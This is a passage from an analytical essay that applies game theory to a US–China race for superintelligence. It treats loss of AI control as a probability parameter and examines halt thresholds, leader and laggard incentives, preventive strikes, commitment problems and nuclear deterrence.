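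They conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption of "defensive realism", the theory that states mainly seek security rather than domination. A government that mainly seeks security wants superintelligence so that nobody else can use it first. Once its rival has stopped, that reason disappears, but the dangers remain. Winning is then worth no more than the status quo, so even a small chance of disaster makes racing alone worse than a mutual halt.

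Real governments may want more than security. Aschenbrenner, for example, hopes the leader will impose safety rules on everyone else. If a government values winning for its own sake, it will keep to a halt only when the danger of racing outweighs what it could gain.

### How much danger is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, works out how large the danger from AI has to be for restraint to make sense. The post answers Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that for people who fear AGI, building it is equivalent to firing it. Ash also argued that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with once its rival switched on a well-behaved system, and concluded that restraint makes sense only if the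 chance of doom is well above 50%.

The post's reply is that nuclear weapons involve two different games. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma. If building costs 1 and a side with the only weapons can take 2 from the other, each side gets 1 if it alone builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its rival builds. Firing them can be a stag hunt. If each side can retaliate, but less effectively after being struck first, then peace is worth 0 to a side, striking first −2, both striking −4, and holding back while the rival strikes −5. Neither side wants to attack a rival that holds back. Building superintelligence resembles firing the weapons, because either act can destroy the side that commits it.

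The post's model uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example. A lone racer always wins, only the winner's AI can do damage, and nothing changes if neither side builds. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the disaster and q the chance that the winner loses control. Racing alone is then worth

(1 − q) × W − q × D.

A mutual halt is worth 0. It is an equilibrium if racing alone is worth less than that, which happens when

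q > W / (W + D).

In the worked example, W was 10 and D was 40, so the threshold is 10 / 50 = 0.2. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two values. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's figure of more than 50% would be right only for someone who thinks the disaster is less bad than winning is good.

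At q = 0.3, the worked example gives these payoffs, with the US payoff first.

| q = 0.3 | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −19, −5 |
| **US races** | −5, −19 | −12, −12 |

If China halts, the United States gets 0 by halting and −5 by racing, so it halts. If China races, the United States gets −19 by halting and −12 by racing, so it races. In this matrix, neither country is tempted to break out of a treaty as long as it expects the other to comply, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted that both would be tempted.

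How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold. To decide whether to break a mutual halt, a government compares only the two outcomes in which its rival halts, and it can't lose the race in either of them. If defeat were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the value of halting alone would fall to −712 and that of mutual racing to −358.5, but racing alone would still be worth −5 and a mutual halt 0. Fear of Chinese domination, however strong, therefore gives Washington no reason to race if China has halted. The odds of winning a two-sided race don't affect the threshold either, so it is the same for the side that is ahead and the side that is behind.

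### How sure each side has to be

Fear of defeat does affect how confident a government must be that its rival will halt before it halts too. In the matrix above, the United States' payoff from halting is 7 lower than its payoff from racing if China races, and 5 higher if China halts. Halting is therefore the better choice only if the chance that China also halts is more than 7 / (7 + 5), or about 58%.

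The required confidence falls quickly as the danger rises.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Payoff from racing alone | Required chance that the rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | −0.5 | 94% |
| 0.3 | −5 | 58% |
| 0.5 | −15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | −30 | 6% |

Just above the threshold, a mutual halt is an equilibrium in theory but would collapse at the first serious suspicion. Lowering the payoff for defeat from −10 to −30 raises the required confidence at q = 0.3 from 58% to 74%.

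Katzke and Futerman argue that far from perfect monitoring could be enough for a halt, because governments need less confidence as the gap between mutual halting and mutual racing widens. That is true when the gap widens because AI is more dangerous, but not when it widens because defeat is worse. In the case just described, the gap grew from 12 to 19 and the required confidence went up.

The paper's examples imply very different levels of trust. With payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a government should halt if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will halt. In the other example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and halting is the safer choice only if it is more than 90% sure that China will halt too.

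### When one side is ahead

In the matrices so far, the two powers are equals. In a May 2026 preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues allow one power to be ahead. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The argument starts from the premise that an uncontrolled AI would harm both sides. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven contrasts such an AI with a missile in *The Selfish Moratorium*, its plain-language summary of the preprint. A missile endangers its developer only through the enemy's response. The summary also contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb, because the scientists of the Manhattan Project understood how their weapon worked and who would suffer if it succeeded. A superintelligence could be as capable as its builders hoped and still turn on them.

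The model has four main variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic strength. It is 0 when the two sides are level.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is the harm to each side if the winner loses control, measured against the value of a safe win.
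- Technological uncertainty determines how much the result depends on luck rather than on the capability gap.

A halt here means a slow, safe build that one side still wins, and the 15% risk of catastrophe applies only if a racer wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5%, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. These estimates cover AI in general, not the extra risk from hurrying, so the 15% is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

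The formula for the leader's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap / uncertainty)).

With uncertainty at 0.1, each side has a 50% chance of winning if their capabilities are equal, and a side that leads by 0.2 has an 88% chance. Racing while the other side halts has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two sides were equal.

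Each side has two thresholds for C. Above the first, it halts if its rival halts, and above the second, it halts even if its rival races. That makes four thresholds in total, or two if the sides are equal.

When two equal sides compete and the winner takes all, each side expects 0.5 from a mutual halt and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) from racing alone. These payoffs are equal at the first threshold, where C is about 1.6. The second threshold, calculated from the formulas in the preprint's appendix, is about 8.9. The next table gives one side's payoffs above and below these thresholds.

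| C | Both halt | Race alone | Both race | Halt alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

C measures how far disaster falls below defeat, which is worth 0, so 1.6 may sound low for an outcome that could include human extinction. The worked example valued winning at 10, losing at −10 and disaster at −40, which gives a C of 1.5, just short of the first threshold. A government that considered defeat as bad as extinction would have a C of 0 and would always race against an equal rival.

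Roussel and colleagues call the combinations of equilibria "worlds". In Preemption, which here means getting AI first rather than attacking, both sides race. In Trust, a mutual halt and a mutual race are both equilibria. In Safe Harmony, both sides halt. The fourth, Subversion, appears only when one side is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the outcome depends on C as follows.

| C | Leader | Trailing side |
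|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.35 | Races | Races |
| Between about 1.35 and 3.56 | Halts | Races |
| Above about 3.56 | Halts | Halts |

In the middle row, Subversion, with C = 2, a leader that halts while the trailing side races still has a 62% chance of winning, and its win will be safe. Racing too would raise that chance to 88%, but a win would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Halting is worth 0.51 to the leader, and racing is worth 0.45.

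In the same contest, however, the trailing side does better by racing if the leader halts. Racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and even after allowing for the risk, racing is worth 0.21 to it and halting 0.12. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a similar tendency among human players.

A large lead therefore makes the leading side easier to restrain and the trailing side harder. Once the gap passes about 0.13, no value of C produces a stag hunt, so neither side has to guess which of two equilibria the other expects. But the trailing side halts only if C is above 3.56, compared with 1.6 when the sides are level.

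Much of the trailing side's reluctance comes from the model's definition of a halt as an agreement to build slowly. A government that signs it while behind has an 88% chance of ending up with nothing. If both sides agreed to stop completely, the trailing side would keep the status quo, as it does in the LessWrong model, and a lead would make no difference to the threshold. Sharing the gains would also help. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the trailing side with a gap of 0.2 halts once C passes about 2.2.

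### What the thresholds depend on

More uncertainty also favours a halt in this model. If it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds between equals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Somebody always wins in the model's formula, so a higher value means that luck plays a larger part in deciding who does, and cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but to represent that, the model would need an outcome in which nobody builds it.

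The 15% figure is both the risk from racing and the speed a racer gains, because safety work reduces capability in the model. If the figure doubles to 30% and the two sides are equal, the first threshold falls to about 0.6, because the added danger makes a mutual halt easier to keep. The second threshold rises to about 21, because a government needs a far stronger reason to halt on its own when a racer that cuts so much safety is very hard to beat.

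The model also gives a halting side perfect safety, but nobody can guarantee that a system that doesn't exist will be safe. If careful development carried a 5% risk, and racing still gave the same increase in speed, the first threshold between equals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The case for a slow build is therefore more sensitive to doubts about safety research than the case for a complete stop, in which neither side builds the system.

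### Halting when the rival is already racing

Supporters of a halt disagree about whether it can ever make sense to hold back against a racer. In the LessWrong model, it makes sense only if disaster is certain, and in the model of Abraham and colleagues it never does. Both models assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger created by the first. Tan's calculation makes the same assumption, which is why the damage cancels out. If holding back doesn't reduce the danger, a government might as well race to improve its chance of winning.

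Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because their halting side can still win. When the two sides are equal, it beats a racer 18% of the time, and those wins are safe. The risk of catastrophe is about 12.3% when one side races and 15% when both do, so a second racer adds 2.7 percentage points. A government has to consider the catastrophe very bad, with a C of almost 9, for avoiding that increase to be worth a lower chance of winning.

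The effect is larger if the loser's AI can also escape. Suppose that in the worked example, the losing side still finishes its own system, with the same chance q of losing control of it, and that either failure ruins both countries. At q = 0.3, the chance of disaster is 30% with one racer and 51% with two. Mutual racing is then worth −20.4, less than the −19 from halting alone. Halting becomes dominant once q passes 0.25. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author accepts that a danger from the loser's AI could produce this kind of harmony at high levels of risk.

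That assumption is hard to reconcile with a decisive advantage, though. A winner able to disarm its rival could presumably shut down the rival's AI project too, so the second system matters less as the winner's advantage grows.

A halting side might also make the racer safer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) models a rival that puts all its effort into speed and none into safety. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. If the other side puts everything into safety, its chance of winning drops from 50% to zero, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. This is the best reply in Grace's model, even though most people would expect such a low risk to favour racing. The result depends on the rival using research that its competitor gives away. Grace calls her models flawed and concludes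 only that the best choice is not obvious.

Grace's simpler games show another way that halting can be the best reply. Two players each own goods worth 10, and building a weapon costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything from the other. In what she calls a "suicide race", everybody loses everything if anybody builds. When either result is equally likely, the payoffs are 0 if neither builds, −1 for building alone, −6 if both build and −10 for holding back alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the chance of ruin is above 90%, holding back is best even against a builder. A player who holds back against a builder is sure to lose 10, but building is then too unlikely to save those goods to be worth its cost.

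### What could keep both sides racing

A stag hunt has two equilibria, in this case mutual racing and a mutual halt, and the United States and China are much closer to mutual racing. Each might prefer that both stop but still wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes this problem for companies that want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

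One reply is that governments can talk. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side binds itself to halt if the other does. The other side would accept the offer and cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would not want to cheat in a stag hunt. The main task is then to reassure each side that the other has stopped, which depends on monitoring. Grace points out that if the United States wants to slow down and hesitates only because of China, China is in an excellent position to propose a slowdown.

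Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can compete hard for something that will harm them, so the race itself does not prove that racing is in both countries' interest. She imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get a better one, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city cannot infer what is inside from the other cities' enthusiasm. The argument is fair, but it leaves open whether the horses really are dangerous.

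A successful halt could also undermine itself. If both sides use the time for safety research and q in the worked example falls from 0.3 to 0.15, racing alone becomes worth 2.5 and each side is again tempted to break out. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if the game unfolds over time, with halting rational only until another gain in safety is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. A treaty that bans superintelligence until it is safe would be hardest to maintain as that point approached, particularly if the two governments disagreed about how much safety was enough.

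The temptation to break the halt could even exist from the start. The threshold for a stable halt depends on the danger to a lone builder, who has less reason to hurry than a government in a close race. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30% when both sides race but only 10% when one side builds alone and takes its time. Breaking a mutual halt is then worth 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again despite the high risk of a two-sided race. This would work only if the builder stayed undiscovered or far enough ahead. If the rival noticed and resumed its own programme, both would be back in the more dangerous race, with a payoff of −12 each.

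*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the further objection that governments care more about relative power than about safety, because defeat is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a future one. In the paper's formal model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Racing is then the best choice whatever the rival does, but that is because the formula leaves out catastrophe. If a government instead gave catastrophe a quarter of its full weight because it seemed distant, D in the worked example would fall from 40 to 10 and the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A halt could still be stable, but only at a level of risk that few governments would acknowledge.

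Supporters of the argument admit that leaders may see the danger this way. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven judges from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they lose. It thinks the perceived danger is rising, and the model shows what would happen if it rose far enough.

A leader could also take the danger seriously and still value winning more. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader argues that the winner might get to use the resources of the whole accessible universe, which could outweigh the loss from extinction. If the gain from winning equals the loss from disaster, the threshold is 50%, and if the gain is twice the loss, it is 67%. The same reader adds that, for a powerful individual who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, a long halt could mean dying of old age instead of living almost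 indefinitely. The post's author doubts that people in government think about life extension in these decisions, but says that the heads of AI companies very well might.

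## The case that mutual racing leads to a first strike

Besides racing or halting, a government could try to stop its rival's programme by attacking data centres, chip factories or the power supply. Some writers expect the losing side in a race to consider such an attack, and it will look more attractive the more each side believes the winner takes everything.

### When a strike beats racing on

The worked example can show when an attack would make sense. Its numbers are still only an illustration: the status quo is worth 0, winning 10, losing −10 and loss of control −40, and the winner's AI escapes control with probability q = 0.1. Suppose both sides are racing and one has fallen so far behind that it has only a 20% chance of winning. If it races on, it expects

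0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10) − 0.1 × 40 = −9.4.

Its alternative is a preventive strike. Let s now be the chance that the strike works, and suppose that a strike that works ends the race for both sides and restores the status quo, worth 0. If the strike fails, the race continues and is still worth −9.4. Either way, the attacker also pays K, the expected cost of any war that follows. Striking beats racing on if

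s × 9.4 > K.

With an even chance of success, the trailing side gains by attacking if it expects the war to do it less than 4.7 units of harm, a little under half the harm of defeat.

The gap between the status quo and what the trailing side expects from the race is 9.4. This is also the largest loss from war at which a strike certain to work would be worthwhile. The gap depends on how well the attacker is doing now and what it fears from the race.

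| Attacker's position | Worked example | If defeat is worth −30 | If q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has halted while the rival races | 13 | 31 | 19 |
| Racing, 20% chance of winning | 9.4 | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| Racing, 50% chance of winning | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Racing, 80% chance of winning | −1.4 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

A government that kept a treaty and then discovered its rival's secret programme would have the strongest motive to attack. The figure of 13 assumes that the government is too late to start racing again. If it could still catch up, it would compare the strike with an even race, and the figure would fall to 4.

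Fear of defeat had no effect on whether a mutual halt was stable, but it strongly affects whether the trailing side in a race will attack. When the value of defeat drops from −10 to −30, the highest war cost that side will accept rises from 9.4 to 23.8. Politicians who describe a rival's victory as the end of their country therefore strengthen the case for attacking once a race has begun.

The greater fear of losing control that made a mutual halt stable, with q at 0.3, also gives the trailing side a stronger reason to attack a rival that won't stop. Even the leader would now prefer the status quo to the race it is winning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, drew both conclusions in a 2023 article for TIME. Katzke and Futerman quote his argument that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They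 reply that leaders who understood the dangers of a race would rarely need such a threat, because the prospect of war might be enough to enforce a halt.

However, a successful strike does not have to end the race for both sides. It might only let the trailing side catch up, or it might knock out the rival and leave the attacker as the only side building superintelligence. For the side with a 20% chance of winning, the gains before subtracting the losses from war are as follows.

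| What a successful strike does | Gain at q = 0.1 | Gain at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the race for both sides | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Brings the two sides level | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Leaves the attacker to build alone | 14.4 | 11.2 |

Greater fear of losing control therefore strengthens the case for a strike only if both sides would then stop developing advanced AI. An ambitious government that thinks the technology is safe has the most to gain from stopping its rival by force and continuing its own development.

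All these gains depend on s, the chance that a strike succeeds. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland using only conventional weapons. If a conventional strike had a 10% chance of success, the trailing side would attack only if it expected the damage from the war to be less than 0.94.

### Why a bargain may fail

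War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they agree on all the facts but have nobody to enforce a deal that one of them will later gain by breaking.

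A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies two explanations for war, incomplete information and the commitment problem, to superintelligence. Satellites can show a rival's data centres but not which algorithms are running in them, so each side may misjudge the other's progress. The post treats the commitment problem as more serious.

The worked example shows how a commitment problem could cause a war. Suppose a strike has an even chance of success and war lowers each side's payoff by 3. The trailing side expects a payoff of −7.7 from striking and −9.4 from continuing to race, so it strikes. The leader, with an 80% chance of winning the race, expects 1.4 if the race is undisturbed but −2.3 if its rival attacks.

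Both would do better if the trailing side dropped out and the leader promised to leave it as well off as before. Suppose keeping this promise reduces the value of winning from 10 to 8. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2. The trailing side's is −4, entirely because the leader's AI might escape control.

But the leader has to keep its promise only after it has won, when its rival can do nothing to enforce it. The leader would then get 8 by keeping the promise and 10 by breaking it. If the trailing side expects the leader to break it, it values dropping out at −13 and attacks instead, and both sides do worse than under the bargain.

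A country that breaks an ordinary treaty risks losing trade and military cooperation. As the LessWrong post points out, a country with a decisive advantage is by definition immune to such pressure. According to the post, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state able to defeat its rival may still lose a lot by doing so. It might lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth, or expose some of its cities to the rival's surviving nuclear weapons. If such losses reduced the leader's payoff from breaking its promise in the example by more than 2, the leader would keep the promise out of self-interest and the bargain would hold.

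Fearon gives a general model of the problem. In a numerical version, two states divide something that yields 1 a year, and either can fight for all of it. Each values next year's return at 90% of this year's, so all the returns together are worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and war would reduce its payoff by 1, so fighting now is worth 4.

Next year, the rival's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% and stay there. The rival will then demand 90% of every future year's return, and the declining state will prefer the remaining 10% to a war on such bad terms. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state, which therefore attacks now. More generally, it attacks if

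δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²,

where p1 and p2 are the rival's chances of winning a war now and later, δ is the weight on next year's return and c is the declining state's cost of war. In this example, a jump to anything above about 57% is enough to cause a war.

War is also easier to avoid when power shifts gradually. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 80% in ten yearly steps of three points. The rival can keep the peace by giving the declining state 67% of the return in the first year and gradually less after that, down to 40% in the last year of the rise. If the chance jumps suddenly, even a whole year's return is too little to make up for what the declining state is about to lose. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by not fighting.

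A bargain is hardest to keep when military power jumps very rapidly, which Katzke and Futerman consider necessary for a decisive advantage. If AI instead changed the balance of power over many years, the country that came first would gain less and would have time to make concessions that satisfy its rival.

Fearon uses the outbreak of war in 1914 as an example, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it would later be able to push harder against Austria, Germany's ally, in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon concludes that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an invasion. He doesn't claim that this motive caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to take the risk. By the same reasoning, Beijing might consider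 a strike even if it was sure that Washington had no plans to attack China.

He also describes a way to avoid a first strike. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. The country leading in AI could similarly share its chips or models, but it would give up some of the lead it had raced to get.

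Delaney writes that the United States could build a promise into its AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without this restriction. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to restrict itself that much, and Beijing would need a way to verify the restriction. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

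### How fear makes the incentive mutual

At q = 0.1, the leader has no reason to attack if a strike would only restore the status quo, because it would give up a race it values at 1.4. A strike that removed the rival and let the leader build alone would gain the leader up to 3.6, but its losses in many wars would exceed that. The leader might still attack if it expected the rival to attack.

Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how each side's fear of being attacked could lead it to strike first. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

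In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0 to both. He then adds a chance that a player attacks even when he shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. With these payoffs, the other player stays peaceful as long as that chance is below 50%. If it is 20% on each side, both accept the risk and choose not to attack. If it rises to 80% on one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, knowing this, attacks too. In this model, small fears either have no effect on the players' choices or make war certain. Schelling had expected them to feed on each other and gradually raise the probability of war.

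The same reasoning can apply to the AI race. Suppose war ends the race and is worth −10 to a side that strikes first, −15 to a side struck first, and −12.5 to each side if both strike at the same time. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Trailing side waits | Trailing side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 1.4, −9.4 | −15, −10 |
| **Leader strikes** | −10, −15 | −12.5, −12.5 |

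Each side prefers to wait if it is sure that the other will, but the trailing side gains only 0.6 by waiting. It strikes if it sees more than about a 19% chance that the leader will strike. The leader has much more to lose and strikes only if it sees more than an 82% chance of attack. But once the leader believes that the trailing side has passed its 19% threshold, the trailing side's preventive motive gives the leader a preemptive one, because the leader now expects an attack and tries to strike first.

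A false alarm could be enough to cause a first strike. Schelling also models warning systems. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but raises more false alarms. These make a mistaken attack more likely, which usually gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both sides can end up in more danger than if they had agreed to react more slowly. A government trying to work out whether its rival is close to superintelligence would face a similar tradeoff between reacting too late and reacting to a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

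Other theorists doubt that mutual fear alone would make rational governments fight. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) describes games that stay completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and argues that this advantage is only one of several factors that matter. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two governments would fight if both preferred peace and their only problem was coordinating on it. European leaders in July 1914 apparently saw large advantages in striking first, but he finds none who thought these made war inevitable.

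Coordination might not be the only problem in an AI race. If a first strike would harm the trailing side by less than 9.4 payoff units and was sure to end the race, that side would strike even if it knew the leader would never attack. A promise not to attack wouldn't reassure it, because it fears losing the race. To prevent the strike, the leader would have to slow down, share the prize or make the strike less likely to succeed.

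When fear is the main problem, Schelling suggests that each side visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one so that they can do business. A leader in the AI race who followed this advice would help keep its rival's nuclear forces safe from a first strike. Aschenbrenner instead hopes that superintelligence will find submarines and sabotage warheads, which would make those forces less safe.

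### From espionage to nuclear war

A government that is falling behind would probably try theft before violence. If it can steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run, it can catch up easily. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States, because poor security would let spies help China keep pace, while good security would block that route and give China more reason to use force. Strict security may also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

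Delaney lists the hostile actions open to China in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on data centres and training runs
- covert sabotage, for instance by hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the continental United States

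He thinks China is much less likely to take the actions near the bottom of the list. The strike inequality suggests why the attacks that risk the least retaliation would come first. Two evenly matched sides each expect −4 from the race. An act of sabotage with only a 10% chance of ending the race is worth 0.4, so it is worthwhile if the expected loss from retaliation is below 0.4. Both sides could find sabotage worthwhile long before either would consider a missile strike.

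The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that both sides would use sabotage. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each increases competition and instability.

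The result on repetition contrasts with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which repeated play could sustain restraint while AGI was far away. Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows one way that repetition can fail to help. Each would like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither could punish a betrayal later, because he would be dead. The last version of Root's model adds a growing risk of misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI, and Root finds that these shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

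Small attacks can lead to larger ones because a failed attack leaves the trailing side with the same problem. Delaney suggests that the United States might respond by moving its AI development to hardened underground sites or by spreading training across many locations. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage would then achieve less, leaving only more destructive options. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to economic and military power, so Washington might mistake a limited attack for the start of something bigger. But gradual escalation would show Washington how serious Beijing was and leave time to negotiate. Delaney adds that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

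Katzke and Futerman explain why an attacker might think it could control escalation. A full American nuclear response would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race. But the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons might lead only to a limited war. Having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. The attacker would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead. In the worked example, a strike that would bring the sides level and has an even chance of success raises the attacker's expected payoff if the war itself reduces that payoff by less than 2.7.

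Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees about a 60% chance that it would take hostile action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it took such action, he sees about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance that China takes such action and the United States refuses to back down.

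### Whether nuclear retaliation would prevent a strike

Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and fear of retaliation might also protect AI programmes. The expected damage from retaliation is part of K in the strike inequality. A strike is not worthwhile as long as the expected loss from war is greater than the expected loss from the race multiplied by the chance that the strike works. Deterrence therefore depends on how a government estimates both losses, and those estimates may change.

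Suppose nuclear war would lower the attacker's payoff by a further 40, as much as loss of control would, leaving aside the other harms of war. For a side with a 20% chance of winning the race and a 50% chance of a successful strike, attacking is worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war is below these levels.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 12% |
| q = 0.3 | 20% |
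| Defeat worth −30 | 30% |
| Defeat as bad as loss of control (−40) | 39% |

The last row describes Katzke and Futerman's "realist" state, which would accept a high risk of nuclear war because it expects to lose everything anyway.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* concludes that mutually assured destruction has become a baseline condition in an AI race and no longer deters. That conclusion is too strong when applied to an attack. The damage from AI cancelled out in Tan's model, but the damage from a nuclear war doesn't, because a government can avoid provoking one by not striking.

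Powell's model of preventive war gives another limit. In his version, war permanently destroys a share d of what the two sides are fighting over. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side attacks when

(increase in the rival's chance of winning a war) × (1 − d) > d.

If the rival's chance is about to rise from 50% to 100%, war is worthwhile only if it would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than that, but a strike on data centres would not if it stayed limited. Whether to attack therefore depends largely on how confident the attacker is that it can keep the war limited. In another paper, on nuclear brinkmanship, Powell finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the stronger resolve. American threats to retaliate might therefore lead China to use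 sabotage instead of missiles, but not prevent an attack.

AI could also change the nuclear balance during the race. Mutual deterrence works only if each side's weapons can survive a first strike. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the long-standing idea of a counterforce attack, which aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear weapons. If the leader in AI were about to become able to carry out such an attack, the trailing side's arsenal might soon stop protecting it. The trailing side would then have a reason to attack the leader's data centres while its nuclear forces could still deter an all-out response.

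However, superintelligence might not be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Delaney points out that governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A country with those warheads could lose the AI race and remain independent. If this prospect raised the value of defeat from −10 to −2, the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war in the worked example would fall from 12% to about 5%. Nuclear weapons are therefore most likely to prevent a strike if they would also protect the loser after the race.

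### When a race might not provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions under which the United States might race without a serious risk of war. One is that its nuclear-armed rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do. But the usual argument for an American race is that China does realise this and will build superintelligence first. If China is unaware, the United States has much less reason to hurry, and openly declaring a race might alert China.

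Katzke and Futerman think the United States probably couldn't hide how close it was to success, because a rival could monitor the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

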